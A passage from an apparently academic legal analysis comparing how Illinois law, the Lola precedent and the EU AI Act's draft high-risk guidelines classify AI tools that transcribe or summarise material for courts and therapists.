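The main official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the EU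 has only gained time.

The guidelines are not final. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, reported other steps on high-risk AI but no final guidelines. Even the final text will not bind courts. The Commission can also change the four conditions or add new ones without a full new law.

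Systems on the market before the rules apply don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. Under the draft guidelines, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A court that buys a summariser in 2027 could therefore use it for some years without the high-risk safeguards, unless an update counts as a significant change.

### Tasks, judgment and effect

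Summaries are hard to classify under all three regimes, even though the regimes use different methods and only the AI Act relies on intended purpose. This suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from the distinction between administrative assistance and professional judgment.

| Output | Illinois: list of tasks | *Lola*: presence of judgment | AI Act in courts: effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
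| Word-for-word transcript | Supplementary support, with consent | Not legal practice | Not high-risk |
| Summary | Supplementary support, with consent | Legal practice if the writer had to judge what mattered | Probably high-risk |
| Recommended plan or ruling | Allowed if the therapist approves it | Legal practice, unless the machine test applies literally | High-risk |

A list is the easiest method to apply. A therapist can find "therapy notes" in the Illinois law without having to define professional judgment, and two therapists will usually agree. But one name can cover a transcript, a summary and an implied diagnosis. Lists also go out of date, because a legislature can name only the tasks it has thought of. Illinois limits the harm from both problems by attaching a modest duty to its middle category, so a product that is hard to classify does not end up with either no rules or a year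 of certification.

Judgment is closest to the reason for licensing professionals, but it is hard to observe. Lola's case depended on how closely his supervisors controlled him, which the documents he sorted would not have shown. A court can still test for judgment in people by asking them what they were free to decide. With software, it has to settle whose judgment counts. The literal reading of *Lola* treats everything a machine can do as clerical, while the Ninth Circuit attributed a program's choices to the company that sold it.

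A test based on a tool's effect on the outcome tracks danger best and would catch the missing email, but a provider has to predict that effect before selling the tool. Researchers could measure it by giving judges the same file with different summaries. Suppose 55% of them ruled for Mr Lind after one summary and 40% after the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 170 judges in each group, and they would have to repeat the experiment after any major change to the model. The Commission does not ask for such evidence. Its draft sorts tools mostly by the kind of task they do and uses material influence to help interpret the categories, so in practice the AI Act also works largely as a list.
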